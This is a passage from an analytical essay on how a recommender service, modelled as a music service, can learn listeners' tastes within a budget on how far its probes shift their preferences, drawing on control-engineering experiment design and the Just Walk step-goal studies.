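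With this design, the service attributes any change between the two evenings to the songs. To guard against other causes, it could withhold the first song from a random half of the listeners and compare the halves on the second evening. But that comparison includes the differences between people's tastes, which have a variance of 1 in the model, so the service would need 20,000 people to reach the same precision.

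A safeguard that needs fewer people is to play the opposite of jazz to a random half of the listeners on the first evening, then jazz to everyone on the second. For the half who heard the opposite first, adding the two responses removes their taste and leaves −b. Any change that affects both halves equally cancels when the service subtracts one half's average from the other's, and 5,000 people are enough again. But this smaller sample is enough only under the linear model. Under biased assimilation, jazz and its opposite move a listener in the same direction, so the two halves would not differ and the service would conclude that it had no influence.

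Larger probes would reduce the number of people needed. With songs of size 2, about 313 people would be enough, but each would end up 0.4 from their baseline. The experimenters will have to decide whether it is better to move fewer people further or more people less before they know b.

### Setting the budget cautiously

Suppose the experiment gives an estimate of 0.1 for b, and the budget allows a final displacement of 0.5. If the estimate were exact, the service could play jazz songs with a total size of 5. But if the true value is higher, playing that much would exceed the budget. A cautious service therefore uses the upper confidence limit of b, here the estimate plus two standard errors.

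| People in the experiment | Standard error | Upper limit of b | Total jazz allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 3.6 |
| 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 4.2 |

(All of these figures are arithmetic from the scalar model. Nobody has set a budget for real listeners in this way.)

The rule lets a service play more songs if it measures its influence well. It also gives controllers a reason to learn b, which they lacked when they could simply alternate opposite songs. Assuming a = 1 makes the rule more cautious, because if influence fades, the same amount of jazz will leave a smaller displacement.

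### When some people are easier to influence

The upper limit in the table is for the average b, so a service that stays within it can still move many individuals too far. Suppose b is normally distributed across listeners, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the service plays everyone 3.6 units of jazz after the 5,000-person experiment, about 35% of listeners will move by more than 0.5.

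A bigger experiment makes this worse. If the service knew the average exactly, it would play 5 units, and about 52% of listeners would exceed the limit of 0.5. The confidence limit allows for error in the average, and the margin it adds, which happened to protect the more suggestible listeners, disappears as that error does. To keep 95% of listeners within 0.5, the service would have to base the budget on a b of about 0.26 and play at most 1.9 units, however precisely it knew the average.

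The problem is worst when the same content moves people in opposite directions. If jazz attracts half the listeners with b = 0.1 and repels the other half with b = −0.1, the average effect is zero. An experiment with 5,000 people would put the upper limit on that average at about 0.04, which allows 12.5 units of jazz. Every listener would then move by 1.25, two and a half times the budget, though the average would not change. The light and daily comic readers may have differed in this way.

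So the service needs to know how much b varies, and the two-evening experiment is nearly useless for measuring that. A standard deviation of 0.1 in b raises the variance of the difference between a person's two responses only from 2 to 2.01. The experiment would need about 320,000 people for that increase to be twice its standard error, and a 0.5% error in the assumed noise variance would be as large as the increase itself. Splitting listeners into groups, such as light and heavy users, works better if the groups differ, but each group needs its own 5,000 people for the same precision.

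The alternative is to measure each listener separately. Estimating one person's b with a standard error of 0.05 takes 17 responses to unit probes of jazz. If her b is 0.1, the service has by then moved her preference by 1.7, more than three times the budget.

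## How much can be learned within an influence budget

The service can learn much more within an influence budget when it already knows b and only has to learn what a listener likes. In the scalar model, with a = 1 and b = 0.1, each probe of size u adds u² to the precision of the service's belief about her taste. To cut the variance from 1 to 0.25, the service has to raise the precision from 1 to 4, so the squares of its probes must sum to 3. It can reach that total with one strong song or a dozen mild ones.

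| Probes | Final displacement | Largest displacement | Path length | Root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1.73 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1.22, then −1.22 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Twelve of size 0.5, alternating in sign | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

(These figures are arithmetic from the model, not measurements of people.)

All three plans leave the service equally certain of her taste. A budget of 0.15 would allow the second and third plans if it limited the final or the largest displacement, but it would allow none of the three if it limited the path length or the root of the summed squares.

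### The least influence that learning requires

The last column is the same in every row because it depends only on the sum of the squared probes, and so does the information. Each probe moves the listener by b u(t), so the root of the summed squares, D, is b√(Σu²). The Fisher information is Σu²/R, where R is the variance of the measurement noise, so the standard deviation of an unbiased estimate is at least √R/√(Σu²). When we multiply the two, the probes drop out:

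standard deviation of the estimate × D ≥ b√R

With b = 0.1 and R = 1, the product is at least 0.1. To halve the error in its estimate, the service has to double D, whatever the size, number or order of its probes.

The bound applies to estimates that use only the responses. A service with a prior needs slightly less influence. In the table, its product is 0.5 × 0.17, or about 0.09. If S is the variance of the prior and V is the variance the service wants, then D = b√(R(1/V − 1/S)). With a budget of 0.1 for D, the service can reduce the variance from 1 to 0.5, and with a budget of 0.5 it can reach 0.04.

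The service can improve on this only by lowering b or R. It might lower b by finding a kind of probe that influences people less, or lower R by recording whether she finished each song, saved it and came back to it. Four signals with independent noise would cut R to a quarter and D to half. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a phone call in the middle of a song spoils all four signals at once. Asking her to rate the song as well might influence her.

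If her taste also changes on its own, the service has to keep probing just to stay as certain as it was. Suppose these changes add 0.05 to the variance every evening. To hold the variance at 0.25, the service then needs a probe of about 0.82 every evening. A budget of 0.5 for D would last about five weeks, including the first few songs that brought the variance down.

### What each kind of limit allows

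In this model, a limit on final displacement doesn't restrict learning. The service can play two opposite songs of any strength, learn any amount from the listener's responses, and leave her where she started.

A limit on the largest displacement restricts how fast the service learns but not how much it can eventually learn. If she may never be more than 0.05 from her baseline, the strongest possible probe has size 1 and moves her from 0.05 on one side to 0.05 on the other. Each response then adds at most 1 to the precision, but the number of responses is unlimited. With a limit of 0.005, the service would need about 300 responses to reach a variance of 0.25. This kind of limit favours many small probes because each one stays within the limit and the next one reverses its effect.

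The twelve probes in the table use only half of the permitted range because they move her to only one side of the baseline. A service could play five probes of 0.46, −0.93, 0.93, −0.93 and 0.46. Their squares also sum to 3, but they keep her within 0.05 of her baseline and return her to it at the end. The path length is 0.37 instead of 0.60.

A limit on path length favours one large probe. It caps the total of the probes' sizes, and for a given total, the sum of their squares is largest when there is only one probe. With a path length of 0.17, one probe reduces the variance to 0.25, while twelve equal probes reduce it only to 0.8.

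A single large probe also depends most heavily on the model being right. A listener may turn off an extremely jazzy song, and the service would have no second response to compare with the first. If no song can exceed size 1, a limit of 0.5 on path length allows five songs and leaves a variance of 0.17. The same limit on the root of the summed squares allows 25 songs and leaves a variance of 0.04.

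### Perpendicular probes

Under biased assimilation, the effects of two perpendicular songs cancel, although those of two opposite songs don't. Suppose a listener's preference is at 30 degrees to the first axis and the step size η is 0.1. A song along the first axis multiplies the preference's first coordinate by 1.1, which turns it to 27.7 degrees. A song along the second axis then multiplies the second coordinate by 1.1. Both coordinates have now grown by the same factor, so scaling the preference back to length 1 returns it to exactly 30 degrees.

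The service doesn't need to know her preference or η for this, as long as η stays constant. The two ratings together are about as informative as one rating of an item she is indifferent to, which is the most informative kind. With more features, the service needs one item along each axis. Her preference then stays within 2.7 degrees of its starting direction throughout the cycle, however many features there are.

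The cancellation is no longer exact if she becomes harder to influence between the two songs. If η falls from 0.1 to 0.05, she ends at 28.9 degrees. If η instead declines gradually, starting at 0.1 and falling as 1/(t + 10), where t counts the songs, the errors add up to only about 1.2 degrees, even if the service repeats the pair forever.

Items that are only roughly perpendicular cause a steady drift. If the second item is at 80 degrees instead of 90, 20 pairs with η = 0.1 turn her preferences from 30 degrees to about 35. Real catalogues contain few exactly perpendicular items, and a service that estimates the items' features from ratings can't be sure which ones are.

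Perpendicular probes also fail in the linear model, where one unit of jazz and one of folk raise both tastes without lowering them again. But a sequence of four songs works in both models: jazz, folk, the opposite of folk, and the opposite of jazz. In the linear model, the effects of opposite songs cancel. Under biased assimilation, each axis gets two songs, so both coordinates grow equally. A service that didn't know which model was right could use this sequence if its catalogue contained opposites of both jazz and folk.

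It would still be wrong about a listener whose preferences move towards every item she hears, as in Lankireddy and colleagues' model. If each song moved her preferences a tenth of the way towards it, the four songs would weaken both of her tastes by more than a third.

### Keeping preferences nearly stationary

A service usually has to play something people enjoy, and they may not want to hear perpendicular items or opposites. Under biased assimilation, the service could instead use the random mixtures from *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*.

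If the service always plays the closest available item, the total shortfall in alignment with the listener's initial preference grows in proportion to the number of songs. The mixtures avoid this by balancing the pulls of several items. For the listener at 30 degrees, the service could choose with equal probability between items at 10 and 50 degrees. She would rate both at 0.94, and their pulls would cancel on average.

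For larger catalogues, the paper finds suitable probabilities by convex optimisation, a type of problem that computers solve reliably. Several conditions have to hold:

- The service must be able to write her initial preference as a sum of items with positive weights, after reversing any items she dislikes. It must also be able to do this mainly with items close to her taste.
- For the guarantee on total shortfall, no two items in the mixture may point in conflicting directions, which means more than 90 degrees apart.
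- Her step size has to fall in proportion to 1/t. With a constant step size, each song keeps moving her and her preference never settles.
- The service has to know her initial preference.

The third condition is stricter than it looks because the proof also requires the first steps to be small. How small depends on a constant that the paper shows only to be at most 175. If the constant is that large and items have two features, the first step size must be below a millionth, compared with 0.1 in the examples here. The true constant may be much smaller, but with the current bound the guarantee could cover only listeners who hardly change anyway. For others, the paper suggests first repeating one suitable item until they become harder to influence, which would draw them towards that item.

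The fourth condition matters most for learning. The abstract says the paper shows how a service can learn enough about an unknown preference to use this strategy, but its result on learning is narrower. If the items played cover every feature, any two initial preferences that are close enough together produce different ratings. Ratings without noise can therefore determine her initial preference, as long as the service already knows roughly what it is and how she responds to items. The paper leaves a method for noisy ratings to future work.

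The service could use perpendicular probes to learn the listener's preference, then switch to the balanced mixture. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.1 and η is constant, about 35 perpendicular pairs would locate her preference to within 1 degree and return her to it. This is a calculation from the model, and nobody has proved a guarantee for combining the two methods.

A service that skipped the first stage could move her preference toward its own mistaken estimate. Suppose her preference is at 20 degrees, but the service thinks it is at 30 and alternates between the items at 10 and 50. With η = 0.1, her preference will be at about 28 degrees after 20 songs. Alternating between these items also makes the mistake hard to notice, because for a preference at 30 degrees, each rating contains only about 12% as much information about its direction as a rating of an item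 she is indifferent to.

### Least-costly experiments

The table at the start of this section fixes the precision and compares the influence needed to reach it. Engineers usually did the opposite and looked for the most informative experiment with a given input power. In *Least costly identification experiment for control*, Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues (2006) instead first work out how accurate a model must be to design a good controller. They then look for an experiment that achieves that accuracy while minimizing its length, the disturbance it causes, or both.

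Sometimes the experiment needs no probes. A factory's existing controller reacts to random disturbances, and those reactions may vary enough to reveal how the system works. In a simulated example by Bombois and colleagues, 4,901 measurements from normal operation were enough. With only 500 to 4,500 measurements, the experiment needed an added signal. A signal designed for the purpose disrupted normal operation a half to a third as much as random noise that met the same requirement.

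If the existing controller is too simple, data from normal operation can't separate the persistence of a person's taste from the service's influence on it. Suppose a service could observe a listener's taste for jazz directly and always played one unit of jazz for each unit of taste. Let a be the effect of her taste today on her taste tomorrow, and b the effect of the jazz she hears. Her taste tomorrow would then be (a + b) times her taste today, plus noise, and the service could learn only the sum from its records. It couldn't distinguish a listener with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 from one with a = 1 and b = 0. If the service also took the previous evening's taste into account when choosing, the amount of jazz would no longer be proportional to today's taste, and enough data would separate the two effects.

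Even then, the wait may be too long. At one response an evening, 4,901 responses would take more than 13 years. Bombois and colleagues also note that an existing controller can be so bad that it is better to finish the experiment quickly and replace the controller. A recommender that was steadily changing its users in ways they didn't want would be a similar case.

The method has three weaknesses when the system is a person. First, it counts only the disturbance added to normal operation, so a music service that used it would ignore the influence its existing recommender already has. Second, the experimenter needs a rough idea of the answer beforehand, because the least disruptive signal depends on the system's unknown properties. Third, the method can require many measurements. When Bombois and colleagues repeated their calculation for 46 plausible systems, the longest experiment required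 5,897.

The last weakness is that these results assume one of the models under consideration is exactly right. As Rojas, Aguero and colleagues (2008) point out, the results account only for errors due to noise. A service that assumed linear movement for someone who followed biased assimilation could run the experiment with the least possible influence and get a precise estimate of a quantity that doesn't exist.

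### Plant-friendly signals and the Just Walk study

Chemical engineers call an input signal plant-friendly if it lets them learn about a plant without disrupting production. They limit how large the inputs and outputs get, how abruptly the inputs change and how long the test lasts. One measure of plant-friendliness is the crest factor, the largest input divided by the root mean square of all the inputs. It is 1 for the twelve alternating probes in the table. If the service played the single probe of 1.73 on one evening and no probe on the other eleven, the crest factor would be 3.5.

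The alternating probes are abrupt, however, because every change is as large as possible. Playing six songs of 0.5 and then six of −0.5 would be smoother and just as informative about her taste, but it would raise the largest displacement from 0.05 to 0.30. A sequence that feels gentler can therefore influence people more.

Researchers have tried signals of this kind on people. Daniel Rivera, who had designed them for chemical plants, worked with health researchers on Just Walk, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk more. *Tutorial for Using Control Systems Engineering to Optimize Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions* (Hekler, Rivera and colleagues, 2018) describes the study. Every morning for 12 weeks, 20 participants received a new step goal between their usual number of steps and double that. They earned between 100 and 500 points for reaching it, with 500 points worth one dollar.

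The goals looked random but followed a 16-day pattern, which the researchers repeated five times. According to *System identification of Just Walk*, they built the pattern from multisines, which are sums of several sine waves. A 14-day pattern would have put the same goals on the same weekdays each time, so they could not have separated the effect of a goal from the effect of the weekday. Repeating the pattern let them fit a model to some cycles and test it on others. It also lets them check for displacement, since a person who responds differently to the same goals in the fifth cycle has changed in some way, though not necessarily because of the goals.

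Hekler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant. The models' fit averaged 19.2% and ranged from 6.3% to 46%. The researchers interpret this percentage as roughly the share of the daily variation in steps that a model explains. These figures are somewhat inflated, because they combine the cycles used for fitting with those used for testing, and the researchers chose each model from many candidates. Even so, an average fit of only 19% after 80 days of deliberate probing illustrates how much noisier people are than the simulated systems in the control papers.

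The probes coincided with an increase in walking. *Smartphone-Based Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity*, a systematic review, reports an average increase of about 2,650 steps a day between the baseline period and the first cycle, from a starting level of about 4,860. Another statistical model gave an increase of about 1,500. There was no group without goals, so some of the increase may have come from wearing a step counter. The increase also doesn't necessarily mean that people came to like walking more.

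The app was meant to increase people's steps, so the researchers had no reason to balance the goals. Every goal was at or above the person's usual level, so on average the goals pushed people to walk more. Learning how people respond required only the variation around that average. A service that doesn't aim to change people's behaviour should avoid the average push. A music service, for example, could keep the variation and centre it on what the listener would have heard anyway.

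*Advancing Understanding of Just-in-Time States for Supporting Physical Activity (Project JustWalk JITAI)*, the protocol for a later study, applies the same idea to the timing of messages. The study switches in a repeatable pattern between four rules for when to send a walking notification, such as sending it only when a person both needs it and is likely to be receptive. The researchers could learn from this which interruptions are useful, and an assistant could use a similar pattern to learn when its questions are useful.

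### Waiting for effects to fade

A service that can't find an opposite for each probe can space its probes out instead. Suppose a = 0.95, so a displacement halves in about two weeks, and the service plays twelve jazz songs of size 0.5. If it plays one every evening, the listener's displacement reaches 0.46. If it plays one every 30 evenings, the displacement never exceeds 0.064, but the twelve songs take 11 months.

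Waiting works only if influence fades. It achieves nothing when a = 1 or under biased assimilation, and some influence on people does seem to last, since ratings of holiday destinations stayed changed for more than two years. In *Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives*, a separate trial of step goals, participants increased their walking by 2,389 steps a day, and then lost about 13 steps a day over the following 110 days. The goals continued throughout that period, so the decline shows that people responded less to the goals but doesn't show what happens after the goals stop.

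When tastes affect each other, an influence can also grow before it fades, and the error bounds of Sattar and colleagues include a factor for this growth. Suppose that each evening a listener's tastes for jazz and blues keep 90% of their value, and her taste for blues also gains half of any shift in her taste for jazz. A shift of 0.1 towards jazz then produces a shift of 0.19 towards blues after nine or ten evenings. If a service checked only her taste for jazz after a week, the influence would appear to be fading, even though the shift towards blues was still growing.

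A more basic difficulty is that what the service has learned may also go out of date during the break. An answer from last month may be useless for judging what she is in the mood for this month. The level to which her taste returns doesn't change, so waiting only delays learning it. Waiting is therefore best for learning about lasting tastes that influence moves only temporarily.

### Spreading probes across people

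If 300 listeners had exactly the same taste, the service could play each of them one song of size 0.1. The squared probes would again sum to 3, and each listener would move by only 0.01. But their total movement would be 3, compared with 0.17 for a single listener who provided all the information. This is the same trade-off as the one between largest displacement and path length, except that the small movements happen to different people. The choice between changing 300 people imperceptibly and changing one person noticeably is a moral question.

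Tastes differ, so data from other people can only give the service a better starting point. If people's other tastes predict half of the variation in how much they like jazz, a new listener's prior variance might be 0.5 instead of 1. The squared probes would then have to sum to 2 instead of 3, and D would fall from 0.17 to 0.14. CAPE, the assistant that asks five questions and predicts the remaining preferences, uses other people's profiles in this way.

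The approach fails for unusual people. In Just Walk, the most common individual model, which used only whether it was a weekend, was the best choice for just a quarter of the participants. Hekler and colleagues estimate that a single model for everyone would probably have picked the wrong variables for the other 75%. If a music service makes the same mistake, it plays an unusual listener what people like her tend to enjoy. In several of the models of preference change, hearing that music would gradually make her tastes more like theirs.

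### Existing records and exploration slots

A service may be able to answer a question from its old records, without influencing anyone further, if they contain enough variation and that variation did not depend on people's tastes. Often the records are not good enough. Hekler and colleagues ran the Just Walk experiment because data from earlier studies did not allow them to estimate and test their model rigorously.

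A service can add suitable variation by reserving some of its recommendations for items chosen at random. Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn* describes a study of how many random recommendations people tolerate. More than 600 people looked for a film to watch on an invented streaming service. The service showed them five recommendations based on the films they had shortlisted, and the researchers replaced anywhere from none to all five with random films.

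With one or two random films, people did not rate the recommendations as significantly less relevant, helpful or transparent, though with about 100 people in each condition, the study could have missed a small effect. With more random films, their opinions got worse and they interacted with the panel much less. A service that explores heavily may therefore learn little, because people ignore its recommendations. Microsoft deliberately used a crude method, random choice, to find the worst harm that exploration could do.

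Satisfaction doesn't measure influence, however. A listener may enjoy a random song because it has begun to change her taste, or be annoyed by one that leaves her taste unchanged. The study ended once participants had chosen a film and answered questions about the system, so it can't show whether any of the films changed what they liked. To find out, the researchers would have had to invite all six groups back some weeks later to rate the same new films.
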